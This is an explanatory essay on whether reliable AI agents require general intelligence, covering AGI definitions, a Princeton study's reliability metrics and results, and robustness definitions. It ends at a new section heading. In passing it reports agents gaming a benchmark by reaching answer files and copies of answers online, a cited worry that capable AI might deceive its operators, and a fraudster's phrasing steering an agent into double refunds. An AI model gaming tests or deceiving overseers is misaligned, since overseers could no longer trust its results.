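# Do reliable AI agents require artificial general intelligence?

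## The question, and what is meant by an agent and by general intelligence

The popular idea of an AI agent is a program that takes a goal from a person and carries it out alone. This idea depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the range of abilities of a human mind. The opposite claim is that engineers can make an agent reliable for stated tasks under stated conditions, and test whether they have succeeded, without AGI.

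The programmer Simon Willison (2024) tentatively made the first claim in *Things we learned about LLMs in 2024*, describing it as something he was "beginning to see". His reason was gullibility, meaning that a language model tends to treat the text it is given as true, so anyone who can give it text can steer it. The general-intelligence view extends his claim beyond that weakness and holds that open-ended delegation to an agent will be unreliable until the agent has general intelligence. A company that accepts this view should keep a person at every important step for now, while one that accepts the rival narrow-robustness view should start listing tasks and testing.

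### What an agent is

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Willison once collected 211 definitions of it on Twitter. He sees two main groups among people who use the word. One group pictures something that acts on their behalf, as a travel agent does, and the other means a language model that runs tools in a loop. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find a similar split between companies. OpenAI emphasizes that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic emphasizes that the model directs its own process and tool use. The dispute about reliability involves both meanings, so an agent here is a language model that calls tools in a loop to pursue a goal and whose actions take effect in the world.

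A passenger writes to an airline's refund agent that the airline cancelled her flight and she wants her money back. The software around the model, called its harness, puts her message into the model's input with the airline's instructions and a list of tools for reading messages, looking up bookings and paying refunds. The model first outputs a request to look up the booking reference she gave. The harness runs the lookup and adds the result to the input, including the fare, payment card and flight status. The model then runs again. It may request another lookup, write to the passenger for a missing detail, or call the refund tool with an amount. The loop ends when the model produces a closing message without another tool call.

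The model outputs text, and the harness turns some of that text into a payment, so engineers can add a limit or a check before the payment is made. But the passenger's message is in the same input as the airline's instructions, and the model has to determine which to follow. Unlike most wrong sentences in a chat, a wrong payment costs the airline money even if nobody notices it.

Many machines act on their own without being intelligent in any meaningful sense. An elevator carries passengers without an operator, and an autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude and heading for hours. Their designers could list nearly every state the machine would meet and what it should do in each, and a pilot or repair crew handles the rest. The view that reliable AI agents require general intelligence is compatible with these examples.

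Self-driving cars are a harder case. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a framework from Google DeepMind, suggests that even a fully self-driving car would probably count as narrow AI, though at a superhuman level. The technology did not yet exist, so the example is not evidence that narrow engineering can produce it, but it shows that a system classed as "narrow" may have to handle many different situations.

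The disagreement concerns open-ended delegation, where the user gives the agent a goal and nobody has listed the situations it will meet. The refund agent is a borderline case. Refunding a cancelled flight that the passenger booked herself is a routine task, similar to an elevator ride. But a passenger might also write from a hospital about a ticket that her daughter bought with a voucher, under another surname, through a travel agency that has since gone bankrupt, and anyone listing situations in advance is unlikely to have included that one.

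### Three claims that run together

"Reliable agents require AGI" can mean that no agent without general intelligence will be reliable at open-ended work. This is the general-intelligence view proper, and a single narrow agent that people could safely leave alone with an open-ended job would refute it. Morris and colleagues come close to holding it. They set out six levels of autonomy, from no AI at all to "AI as an Agent", a fully autonomous system, and predict what sort of AI would make each level workable. For each level between those two, they name some narrow system that might be enough, but for the agent level they name only the two highest grades of general AI. Their reason is that they suspect autonomy works badly unless the system knows when to ask a person for help and can model what other people think. These predictions appear in a table and are not based on measurements, and the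 full autonomy they describe goes well beyond what an agent at a refund desk would need.

Someone might also mean that general intelligence is sufficient for reliability. Morris and colleagues lean towards this view about plain mistakes: they expect an AI at the level of a human expert across most tasks to lower the risk of incorrect execution. They are less hopeful about purpose, since a system that outperforms its operators might deceive them to reach a badly specified goal. Human beings are hard to reconcile with the view that general intelligence is sufficient because, as Morris and colleagues observe, people are generally intelligent but perform inconsistently across tasks. An experienced refund clerk can still transpose two digits or believe a customer's false story. Airlines that employ such clerks stay solvent partly through approval limits, second signatures and audits, which don't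 make the clerks more intelligent.

Another claim is that reliability is part of what "general intelligence" means. In a passage that Morris and colleagues quote, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of large language models, defines AGI as flexible and general, with "resourcefulness and reliability" that at least match those of people. Under that definition, an unreliable AGI is a contradiction in terms.

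One of these claims can be true without the other. Someone who thinks general intelligence is necessary but not sufficient should expect trustworthy agents to require further work after AGI arrives.

### Definitions of general intelligence

The definition of AGI determines how much of this anyone can test. Morris and colleagues grade systems on performance, which is how well a system does compared with people who have the relevant skill, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it reaches that performance. The performance grades are Emerging (equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person), Competent (at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults), Expert (the 90th), Virtuoso (the 99th) and Superhuman. A general system earns a grade by reaching it on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. They think "Competent AGI" best matches what many earlier writers meant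 by AGI. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, follows up with a taxonomy of the human cognitive abilities that an AGI should match.

This scheme treats reliability as part of performance. When other researchers proposed that the language models of 2023 were already AGIs, Morris and colleagues replied that a model which writes code or does mathematics without being reliably correct does not yet perform well enough. They expect "most" tasks to mean a very high share, but less than 100 per cent. A Competent AGI could therefore process refunds as well as the median clerk but fail badly at some related task, and the airline could not tell from the grade which one. They also grade what a system is capable of, and acknowledge that it may do worse in deployment.

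*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that equals or surpasses a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. The paper measures this with a score out of 100, based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory from psychometrics. Psychologists derived the theory from more than a century of statistical work on ability tests, and it divides human intelligence into broad abilities, each containing narrower ones. The paper gives each of ten broad abilities 10 per cent of the score and specifies tasks to test the narrow abilities within them. For example, in science a model earns one point if it is proficient in one of physics, chemistry and biology, and two points if it is proficient in at least two. Top marks in American Advanced Placement exams count as proficiency, once the evaluator has checked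 for memorised answers.

| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
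| Total | 27 | 57 |

The website of Hendrycks and colleagues still quoted these two totals in August 2026, so they say nothing about the models of that year.

Because the model scores zero for storing memories, the refund agent begins each conversation with no memory of earlier ones. Developers work around this by giving the model long records of what happened before. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they produce a brittle illusion of generality, while a defender of the narrow-robustness view would call them engineering. The workaround may be enough for refunds that take ten minutes, but Hendrycks and colleagues expect it to fail on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

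The airline could learn little about reliability even from a full score. Reynolds (2025) remarks in *From Checklists to Clusters* that evaluators test each system once and score it, and one pass cannot show whether the system would pass again. Hendrycks and colleagues do ask evaluators to rephrase questions, mainly to catch models that were trained on the test, and their retrieval tasks penalise made-up facts. The definition also excludes autonomous agency, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a comparison of AGI definitions. Because the definition mostly leaves out reliability and agency, researchers can test whether they occur with general intelligence or without it.

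OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition requires some reliability, though how much depends on the job. A system that needs a supervisor at every step is not highly autonomous, and one that keeps overpaying does not outperform a human clerk. Hendrycks and colleagues reject economic definitions because narrow products such as the iPhone earn billions without being generally intelligent. Morris and colleagues object that a system may be able to do valuable work that law or custom keeps it from doing.

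OpenAI has since used the term AGI more loosely. When it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man gave a definition, a test or a threshold. According to *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), published by the Chinese business site Huxiu, Brockman also said that the term was no longer linked to OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and had become more of a spiritual concept. Nobody can test whether reliable agents require AGI in this looser sense.

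Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, describes AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of humans. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*, that one would also want "pretty consistent, robust behavior across the board for all cognitive tasks". He found the models of the time very strong in some areas and surprisingly weak in others. He has since shortened his forecast, and by the autumn of 2026 he expected AGI within two to three years. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* still lists greater consistency among the things he thinks must come first.

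Including reliability in the definition of AGI is sensible as a laboratory's goal, but it doesn't help settle whether reliable agents require AGI. If AGI means broad ability together with consistency over all cognitive tasks, then "AGI is reliable" is true by definition, even if nobody could ever build one. The airline still needs to know whether an agent without broad ability can be consistent over refunds, or over whatever passengers send in, and whether broad ability brings consistency over all cognitive tasks. The definition answers neither question. It also allows someone who believes that AGI is sufficient for reliability to dismiss any failure by a very capable agent on the grounds that the agent was not yet AGI. A fair test has to measure general intelligence by breadth of ability or, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposes, by how far a system generalises beyond what its makers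 prepared it for. It then has to measure reliability separately, as a group at Princeton has tried to do.

### What a claim about reliability has to fix

"The refund agent is reliable" is true or false only once someone specifies the tasks, the conditions, the required success rate, and whether anyone is trying to make the agent fail.

The tasks might be narrow, such as refunds for cancelled flights on tickets the airline sold itself, or broad, such as anything a passenger might call a refund. The conditions include the language passengers write in, whether the booking system is up, and the harness. The harness can make a large difference. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark in which agents explore unfamiliar environments without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the standard harness of ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, and 99.9 per cent in a harness that preserved the model's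 reasoning between requests. Even the higher score applies only to closed, deterministic puzzles. ARC Prize's organisers say these puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

The success rate an agent needs depends on how much harm a failure does. An agent that settles 99 per cent of requests correctly gets 100 wrong in every 10,000. The airline can tolerate those errors if they are overpayments of a few dollars, but not if the agent cancels the tickets of people waiting at the gate. Matching human performance may not be enough. Morris and colleagues suspect that the public will accept self-driving cars only if their performance is superhuman, well above that of the drivers they replace.

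A success rate is also an average over the requests an agent happens to receive, and an attacker can choose those requests. Suppose that one phrasing in a million makes the agent pay a refund twice. If passengers are honest, the airline may never see this happen, but a fraudster who finds the phrasing will use it repeatedly and could empty the account, even though the agent's test results are unchanged. Proponents of the general-intelligence view have little objection to an agent that refunds honest customers for the airline's own cancelled flights, up to a modest sum, with a 99 per cent success rate. They expect failure when the requests are open-ended, the sums are large and some of the people writing in are thieves. For those cases, proponents of the narrow-robustness view have to show either that engineering can make the agent reliable enough or that the airline doesn't need to delegate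 that much.

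## What reliability is, and how far it has followed accuracy

In systems engineering, reliability is the probability that a system will do its job without failing, over a stated length of time and in stated conditions. A manufacturer can calculate this for a pump because buyers and sellers agree on what counts as a failure, how many hours a day the pump runs, and how hot the room may get. Some industries also set the required reliability according to the harm a failure would do. Aviation certification, for example, aims for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours and sets looser targets for minor faults.

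Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that this definition does not yet transfer to AI agents. It can be unclear whether an agent has failed, for example if the refund agent pays the right amount after skipping the identity check. Requests are open-ended, so there is no fixed mix of them for calculating a failure rate. Conditions also shift as the airline updates its software and passengers change how they write.

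An airline could still settle all three for a narrow job, such as refunding its own tickets for cancelled flights. It could define a wrong refund, draw test requests from its records, and test against one version of the booking system. It could not do this for a job that covers anything a passenger might ask. So a classical reliability figure can be calculated only for the kind of delegation that proponents of the narrow-robustness view defend.

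Rabanser and colleagues instead offer a "working operationalization", a set of measurements that researchers can make now, without a formal definition. They found the same four concerns in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and car-making. Consistency is whether a system behaves the same way each time under the same conditions. Robustness is how well it performs when conditions change, which in this study means rewordings, faults and new data formats. Predictability is whether the system can predict when it is likely to fail. Safety is how often it breaks its rules and how much harm follows. The study leaves out attackers. It also leaves out uptime and ease of repair, which depend more on the servers than on the agent.

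### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose an airline repeatedly tests two refund agents on the same ten requests, and both are 60 per cent accurate. The first always solves the same six requests and fails the other four. The second has a 60 per cent chance of solving any request on each attempt.

One common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits work where someone can look at several attempts and keep a good one. At a refund desk every attempt pays out money, so pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, is more useful. The first agent scores 0.60 on both measures at five attempts, because it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. The second scores higher on pass@5, at 0.99 (1 − 0.4⁵), but much lower on pass^5, at 0.08 (0.6⁵).

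Rabanser and colleagues use a measure they call outcome consistency. For each task, let p be the share of runs in which the agent succeeds. A pass-or-fail result has a variance of p(1 − p), which is largest when p is ½, where it equals ¼. Expressing the variance as a share of that maximum and subtracting it from 1 gives 1 − 4p(1 − p), which simplifies to (2p − 1)². The score is the average over all tasks:

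outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)²

The first agent has a p of 1 or 0 on every task and scores 1. The second has a p of 0.6 on every task and scores 0.2², or 0.04.

The airline could send the first agent's four failing requests to its clerks, but only if it can recognise them. A consistency of 1 means that the same message gets the same result each time, not that anyone can tell beforehand whether a new message will succeed or fail. Steady failure also scores the same as steady success, so an agent that never refunds anyone has a consistency of 1.

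The score comes out too high when there are few runs, because chance alone often makes most of them succeed or most of them fail. An agent that succeeds at random half the time should score 0, but its average score would be 0.20 with five runs and 0.33 with three.

This calculation was wrong in the first version of the paper, which used a formula for estimating the variance of a large population from a small sample. That formula overstates the spread of pass-or-fail results, and the paper then set negative scores to zero. Any task on which the runs disagreed even once scored zero, so the old figures are the share of tasks on which all runs agreed. Four readers independently reported the mistake, according to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard.

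### How the study measures the rest

An agent can reach the same result in different ways. The refund agent might pay the passenger and then cancel the ticket on one run, but cancel first on the next. If the connection fails between the two steps, the passenger has both the money and the seat in the first case, and neither in the second. Rabanser and colleagues compare the mix of actions across runs using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions. They compare the order by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. They also measure how much the cost and time of a task vary.

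The robustness score is accuracy under changed conditions divided by accuracy under normal conditions, capped at 1. An agent whose accuracy falls from 60 to 48 per cent when passengers reword their requests scores 0.80.

Predictability is measured from the agent's own confidence. After each task, the model is prompted to rate from 0 to 100 how confident it is that its solution is correct. Calibration is how well this confidence matches the results, so an agent should complete 80 per cent of the tasks on which it reports 80 per cent confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. An agent that succeeds 70 per cent of the time and reports 70 per cent confidence on everything has perfect calibration and no discrimination. The airline would know how many bad refunds to expect but not which ones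 to check. The dashboard's overall predictability score is the Brier score, which reflects both properties. It is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

Rabanser and colleagues describe a case in which Air Canada's website chatbot confidently told a man travelling to a funeral that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, although the airline's policy ruled that out. A tribunal in British Columbia held the airline responsible for the chatbot's answer and ordered it to pay damages. The researchers argue that calibration tests would have revealed such a weakness in advance. That is plausible, but they did not test the chatbot.

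Safety has two parts, compliance and harm severity, which a language model, GPT-4o, assesses from the record of each run. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent broke none of its listed rules, such as verifying the customer's identity. Harm severity covers only the runs with a violation. The worst violation in each gets a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1, and the score is 1 minus the average weight. The overall reliability score excludes safety because averaging could hide a rare disaster.

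### Fifteen models and two benchmarks

The published study covers 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each model worked as an agent on two benchmarks. GAIA, a test for general assistants, consists here of 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Each question has one checkable answer, and people typically get more than 90 per cent right. In τ-bench, the agent deals with a simulated airline customer and has tools for changing bookings and paying refunds. It succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

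The τ-bench tasks resemble the refund agent's job, but 24 of the original 50 airline tasks contained errors, so the study uses only the other 26. Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for τ-bench says that some answer keys had the wrong passenger details and others required the agent to cancel flights that the airline's policy forbade it to cancel. Bad answer keys can make an agent look less reliable than it is, because it may solve a task, report high confidence and still be marked wrong. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh)* gives the model an accuracy of 51.6 per cent and a predictability of 0.65 on all 50 tasks. On the 26 verified tasks, the university lists 67.7 per cent and 0.78.

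In the paper, the researchers ran each task five times. Where a model allowed it, they set the temperature to zero, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of words, but small differences in how the servers carry out the arithmetic can still change the output. They also used GPT-4o to reword each task in five ways, with the typos, abbreviations and incomplete sentences typical of real users. The test harness changed the format of the data that tools returned, such as 14:00 to 2:00 PM, and simulated timeouts, server errors and similar faults in 20 per cent of tool calls.

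### What improved with accuracy

Overall reliability, the plain average of consistency, robustness and predictability, rose much less than accuracy over the 24 months. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from March 2024, averaged 16.7 per cent accuracy over the two benchmarks and scored 0.69 for reliability. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, averaged 71.1 per cent accuracy and scored 0.84 for reliability. The highest reliability score of any agent was 0.87.

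The separate measures moved very differently. The τ-bench figures in the table come from Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5* pages, and the GAIA figures come from its *Benchmark* page for that test.

| Measure | Claude 3 Haiku, τ-bench | GPT-5.2, τ-bench | GPT-5.5, τ-bench | Claude 3 Haiku, GAIA | GPT-5.2, GAIA | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
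| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to faults | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Compliance | 0.36 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 is almost four times as accurate as Claude 3 Haiku but only slightly more consistent. The published scores for both models fit three runs per task, not five, and with so few runs, only a few combinations of results could produce those scores. Of the 26 tasks, GPT-5.5 must have solved 18 or 19 every time, failed two or three every time, and had mixed results on five. Claude 3 Haiku must have solved one to three every time, failed 16 to 18 every time, and had mixed results on seven.

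An airline would see a much bigger improvement than the consistency scores suggest. The number of tasks with mixed results hardly changed, but most of the others went from failing consistently to succeeding consistently. Pass^3 rose from at most 12 per cent of tasks to at least 69 per cent. But GPT-5.5 still handled about one request in five differently from one run to the next.

The results on GAIA are less encouraging. GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, but outcome consistency rose only from 0.58 to 0.60. Claude 3 Haiku's outcome consistency was 0.84, as high as any agent's on this benchmark, mostly because it repeatedly failed the same questions.

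Smaller models often match or beat larger ones on consistency. Princeton University's *Key Findings* page attributes this to larger models having more ways to approach a task. That may be part of the reason, but low accuracy also explains a good deal. On the dashboard, the four agents with accuracy above 74 per cent have outcome consistency between 0.81 and 0.87, while the five with accuracy between 44 and 53 per cent score only 0.55 to 0.73. Claude 3 Haiku, the least accurate agent, scores 0.80. Agents with middling accuracy can vary the most because they solve many tasks only some of the time.

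Agents also tend to choose the same kinds of action from run to run but vary the order. On τ-bench, GPT-5.5 scored 0.88 for consistency in its mix of actions and 0.82 for their order.

The agents scored close to the maximum on robustness to faults. On GAIA, all of the 15 agents except GPT-5.2 kept at least 95 per cent of their accuracy when tool calls failed. But the test was mild. According to the paper's appendix, the software that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times, with a 30, 50 and then 70 per cent chance of recovery. A fault persists through all three retries in 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 per cent, of cases. Since only 20 per cent of calls are given a fault, the agent sees an error in about 2 per cent of its calls. The near-perfect scores are therefore weak evidence of how an agent would cope if the booking system were down all afternoon.

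Rewording caused more trouble. On GAIA, scores for robustness to rewording ranged from 0.66 to 1.00, and the agent with the best overall reliability lost 23 per cent of its accuracy when the questions were phrased casually. Most recent models handled rewording well on τ-bench. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a reworded request to an airline still leads to one of a few valid tool calls, which limits the harm from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different web search and build on whatever it finds.

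Calibration has clearly improved. Older models reported high confidence in tasks they went on to fail, while the confidence that newer models report, especially Anthropic's, is closer to their true success rates. Discrimination has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where the most accurate agent (79.2 per cent) scored 0.57 for discrimination, barely better than guessing. Even on τ-bench, the gain has limited practical value so far. If an airline let each agent handle only the cases for which it reported the most confidence, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 would do modestly better than on a random selection, and the other agents would do no better.

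Recent models also broke far fewer rules. Claude 3 Haiku broke at least one rule in 64 per cent of its τ-bench runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 6 per cent (five of 78). The violations in those five runs had an average severity weight of 0.6, between "medium" and "high". The most common violation in every model was a wrong charge or refund, and paying the correct amount is a refund agent's main task.

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which has few tools and written rules, and hardly at all on GAIA, which is closer to open-ended delegation. Supporters of narrow robustness can cite the τ-bench result, and their opponents can cite the GAIA result. The comparison doesn't show which side is right, because the two benchmarks differ in much besides openness, including difficulty and how they grade answers.

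### Problems with the overall score

The finding that reliability lags behind accuracy depends on how the researchers combined the measures. On PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, a reviewer of the earlier, 14-model version recommended acceptance but objected to weighting the measures equally. A bank would care far more about harm than about varying costs, while a research assistant's users might care more about the costs. The reviewer also suspected that some of the measures overlap, which would make the average count the same property twice.

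The dashboard figures support the suspicion about overlap, particularly between predictability and accuracy. Across the 15 agents, accuracy correlates at 0.93 with predictability, 0.43 with outcome consistency and 0.31 with robustness, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. Predictability follows accuracy so closely partly because of how it is scored. An agent that always reports 100 per cent confidence gets a Brier-based score equal to its accuracy, so it can raise that score just by succeeding more often, without getting better at judging when it will fail.

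Robustness has the opposite problem. It was already 0.92 for Claude 3 Haiku, so a third of the overall score had little room to rise. This makes the overall score seem to improve slowly next to accuracy, which started at 16.7 per cent. It still has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy, so more accurate agents nearly always score higher on reliability. Stagnant consistency on GAIA and weak discrimination are better evidence for the Princeton group's thesis than the overall score is.

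The reviewer also doubted two of the inputs. A model's self-reported confidence can change with the wording of the question, and a language model that judges harm may itself be unreliable. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge the second problem. They defend self-reported confidence by arguing that companies using commercial models usually cannot access the model's internal probabilities and have no practical alternative.

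Each benchmark also used only one harness, and the harness can matter more than the model. CORE-Bench Hard, another benchmark the group runs, tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* page lists a score of 33 per cent for that model in the general-purpose harness the reliability study used for GAIA, and 42 per cent in a harness called CORE-Agent. The model scored 78 per cent with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding harness, according to Princeton University's *Claude Opus 4.5*. Princeton University's *HAL* page reports that the group declared the benchmark solved after manual corrections to the grading.

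Better harnesses exist for GAIA too. In June 2026 Steel.dev, which collects benchmark results, listed leading systems at about 92 per cent, while the best agent in the Princeton study scored 79.2 per cent. The leading entries mostly combine several models, and the public leaderboard uses a different set of questions, so the gap only roughly indicates how much a better harness helps. Nobody has measured how consistent those systems are. If an airline adds retries, checks and a second model to its refund agent, the agent's reliability might be very different from what the study measured.

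The group also found faults in its own GAIA harness. Agents could reach a file that contained the correct answers, and they often went straight to websites with copies of them. Every task with an Excel spreadsheet failed because a piece of software was missing. A bug like that lowers accuracy but raises consistency, because the agent fails those tasks every time. The researchers fixed these problems for the final version of the paper.

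### Whether enough accuracy makes reliability redundant

Someone who thinks general intelligence is enough for reliability could accept all these results and reply that they describe a temporary stage. An agent that always succeeds is consistent by definition, and it can truthfully claim full confidence every time. On this view, if AGI brings near-perfect accuracy, engineers won't have to pursue reliability separately.

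Very accurate agents can be only slightly inconsistent, because an agent with accuracy a cannot have an outcome consistency below (2a − 1)², however its failures are distributed across tasks. The minimum is 0.04 at 60 per cent accuracy, 0.64 at 90 per cent and 0.96 at 99 per cent.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the objection holds at perfect accuracy but call it "practically vacuous", because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks. Below perfect accuracy, they argue, two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how they fail, as the two 60 per cent agents do. In *New Paper*, an essay about the first version of the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent doing high-stakes autonomous work needs between 99.9 and 99.999 per cent accuracy before reliability stops being a separate concern. They doubt that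 language-model agents are on course to reach that level. No agent in the study averaged more than 80 per cent over the two benchmarks, though the newest dates from May 2026 and the group had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8.

They also give a reason they could be wrong. If the trend in their first set of results continued in a straight line, agents would reach full reliability in about three years. They expect progress to slow, because cutting failures from 10 per cent to 1 per cent is probably about as hard as cutting them from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, but they cannot test this with their data.

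They concede more than they need to about an agent with 100 per cent accuracy. Accuracy measures performance under one set of conditions, while robustness compares performance under two. An agent could process every request in a test perfectly and still fail when passengers write in slang, or when the booking system starts returning dates in another format. Even a low failure rate doesn't measure how much harm each failure does. Accuracy would make robustness redundant only if the airline measured it over every wording and condition the agent will meet, and nobody has a complete list of those for open-ended delegation.

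## What robustness has been taken to mean

Under most definitions, a system is robust if it still performs well when something changes, but the definitions differ over what may change. Engineers can list the changes in advance, limit their size, let an attacker choose them, or leave them unspecified. Two suppliers could therefore each truthfully promise an airline a "robust" refund agent and deliver agents that fail in different ways.

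### What a robustness claim has to state

The philosophers Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, treat robustness as a relation, so a claim that a system is robust is incomplete until someone says to what. A complete claim has four parts. The robustness target is what must stay stable, and the robustness modifier is what changes. The domain is the range of changes under consideration, and the target tolerance is how far the target may move. A target T is robust to a modifier M if

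for every m in D: d(T, T | do(M) = m) ≤ α

Here D is the domain, α is the tolerance, and d measures the distance between two values of the target. do(M) = m means that someone sets the modifier M to m and lets the effects follow.

Suppose the refund agent settles 90 per cent of English requests correctly, and the airline wants its accuracy in Spanish and Polish to stay within three percentage points of that figure. The target is accuracy, the modifier is the language, the domain is those two languages, and the tolerance is three points. If accuracy is 89 per cent in Spanish and 84 per cent in Polish, the agent is not robust. This is true even if only one passenger in a thousand writes in Polish, because every change in the domain counts equally. Freiesleben and Grote contrast this with uncertainty estimates, which weight each situation by its probability and can look reassuring when a disaster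 is possible but unlikely.

Taken literally, the formula would also fail an agent that did six points better in Polish, because a distance ignores direction. For accuracy, it makes sense to count only losses. Even then, an agent that gets every request wrong is perfectly robust, because its accuracy can't fall. Freiesleben and Grote accept that robustness is relative to where a model starts. They write that if a model does badly even on fresh examples from its training conditions, "robustness is the least of its problems".

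Whether an agent counts as robust also depends on the choice of target. Suppose the agent is 90 per cent accurate however passengers phrase their requests, but each phrasing makes it fail on a different tenth of them. Its accuracy is robust to phrasing even though its individual decisions are not. *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* argues that the usual practice of measuring robustness through scores such as accuracy lacks a theoretical justification. The target could also be the goal an agent pursues, which might change while the agent's skill stays intact.

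### Changes an engineer can list

Since at least 1990, software engineers have defined robustness as the degree to which a system functions correctly "in the presence of invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions". The definition appeared that year in a glossary from the IEEE, an engineering association. As Ladkin points out in *Robustness of software* (2020), the word "degree" makes robustness a quantity, so it is more useful to ask how robust a system is than whether it is robust.

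Whether an input is invalid depends on what the programmer has specified. Ladkin's example is a hospital database of body temperatures. A reading of −30°C is invalid because no living patient could have it. If a nurse measures 38°C and types 36, the entry is wrong but valid. A reading of 34°C is invalid if the programmer sets the permitted range at 35 to 38, but valid if the range is 33 to 40. Established techniques can guarantee that such a program never stops with an error on an invalid value, so ordinary software can be perfectly robust in this sense.

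This definition works for the refund agent's tools but not for its model. The booking lookup can reject a reference with too many characters, but the model accepts any text, so almost nothing a passenger writes is invalid. If a passenger claims a refund by saying a flight was cancelled when it left on time, the message is well formed but false, like the nurse's 36. An agent that handled every invalid input correctly could still pay every false claim.

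According to *Robustness testing*, an overview of the methods, testers often send many valid and exceptional inputs to a program's interface and pass the program if it doesn't crash or hang. This test is easy to run because nobody has to know the correct output for any input, but it would miss an agent that overpays without crashing.

The part of the definition about environmental stress applies to agents, although Ladkin thinks it hardly applies to software, because 2 plus 3 is 5 at any room temperature. The refund agent's environment, for example, includes a booking system that may time out and a payment service that may be down.

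The airline also has to decide what counts as correct during an outage. Shahrokni and Feldt (2013), in *A Systematic Review of Software Robustness*, describe graceful degradation, in which a system delivers part of its service when it cannot deliver all of it. An agent degrades gracefully if it records the claim and tells the passenger that payment will be late, rather than confirming a payment that never went through. Most of the 144 papers they reviewed tested existing software or proposed designs. Few helped with specifying how robust a system needs to be, which an airline has to do before it can buy an agent.

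The EU's AI Act also covers faults. Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. It suggests backups and fail-safe plans. Providers must declare a system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the article does not require them to declare robustness and sets no threshold for either. In Freiesleben and Grote's terms, it names kinds of change but does not specify the domain or the tolerance. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret the requirement as resilience against performance disruptions and find shortcomings in the provisions. A refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the airline would have to set its own standard anyway.

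A vague standard can do harm. In 2019 the Post Office told the English High Court that Horizon, its branch accounting system, was robust. Its barrister meant that the system worked well in the overwhelming majority of cases and that controls kept the risk of lasting errors very small. The court found that Horizon could have completed some transactions incorrectly and had shown others that never took place. Prosecutors had already relied on Horizon's records to accuse sub-postmasters, who ran the branches, of fraud, and courts had convicted some of them.

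Ladkin objects that the barrister was describing reliability and recovery from failure, not the handling of invalid inputs. To support the barrister's claim, the Post Office would have needed to estimate how often a transaction fails, how often each safeguard fails, and how often they all fail together. If a safeguard depends on the same database as the transaction it protects, both will fail when the database goes down. An airline that adds a second model to check refunds has a similar problem if both models read the same false message.

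### Changes within a bound

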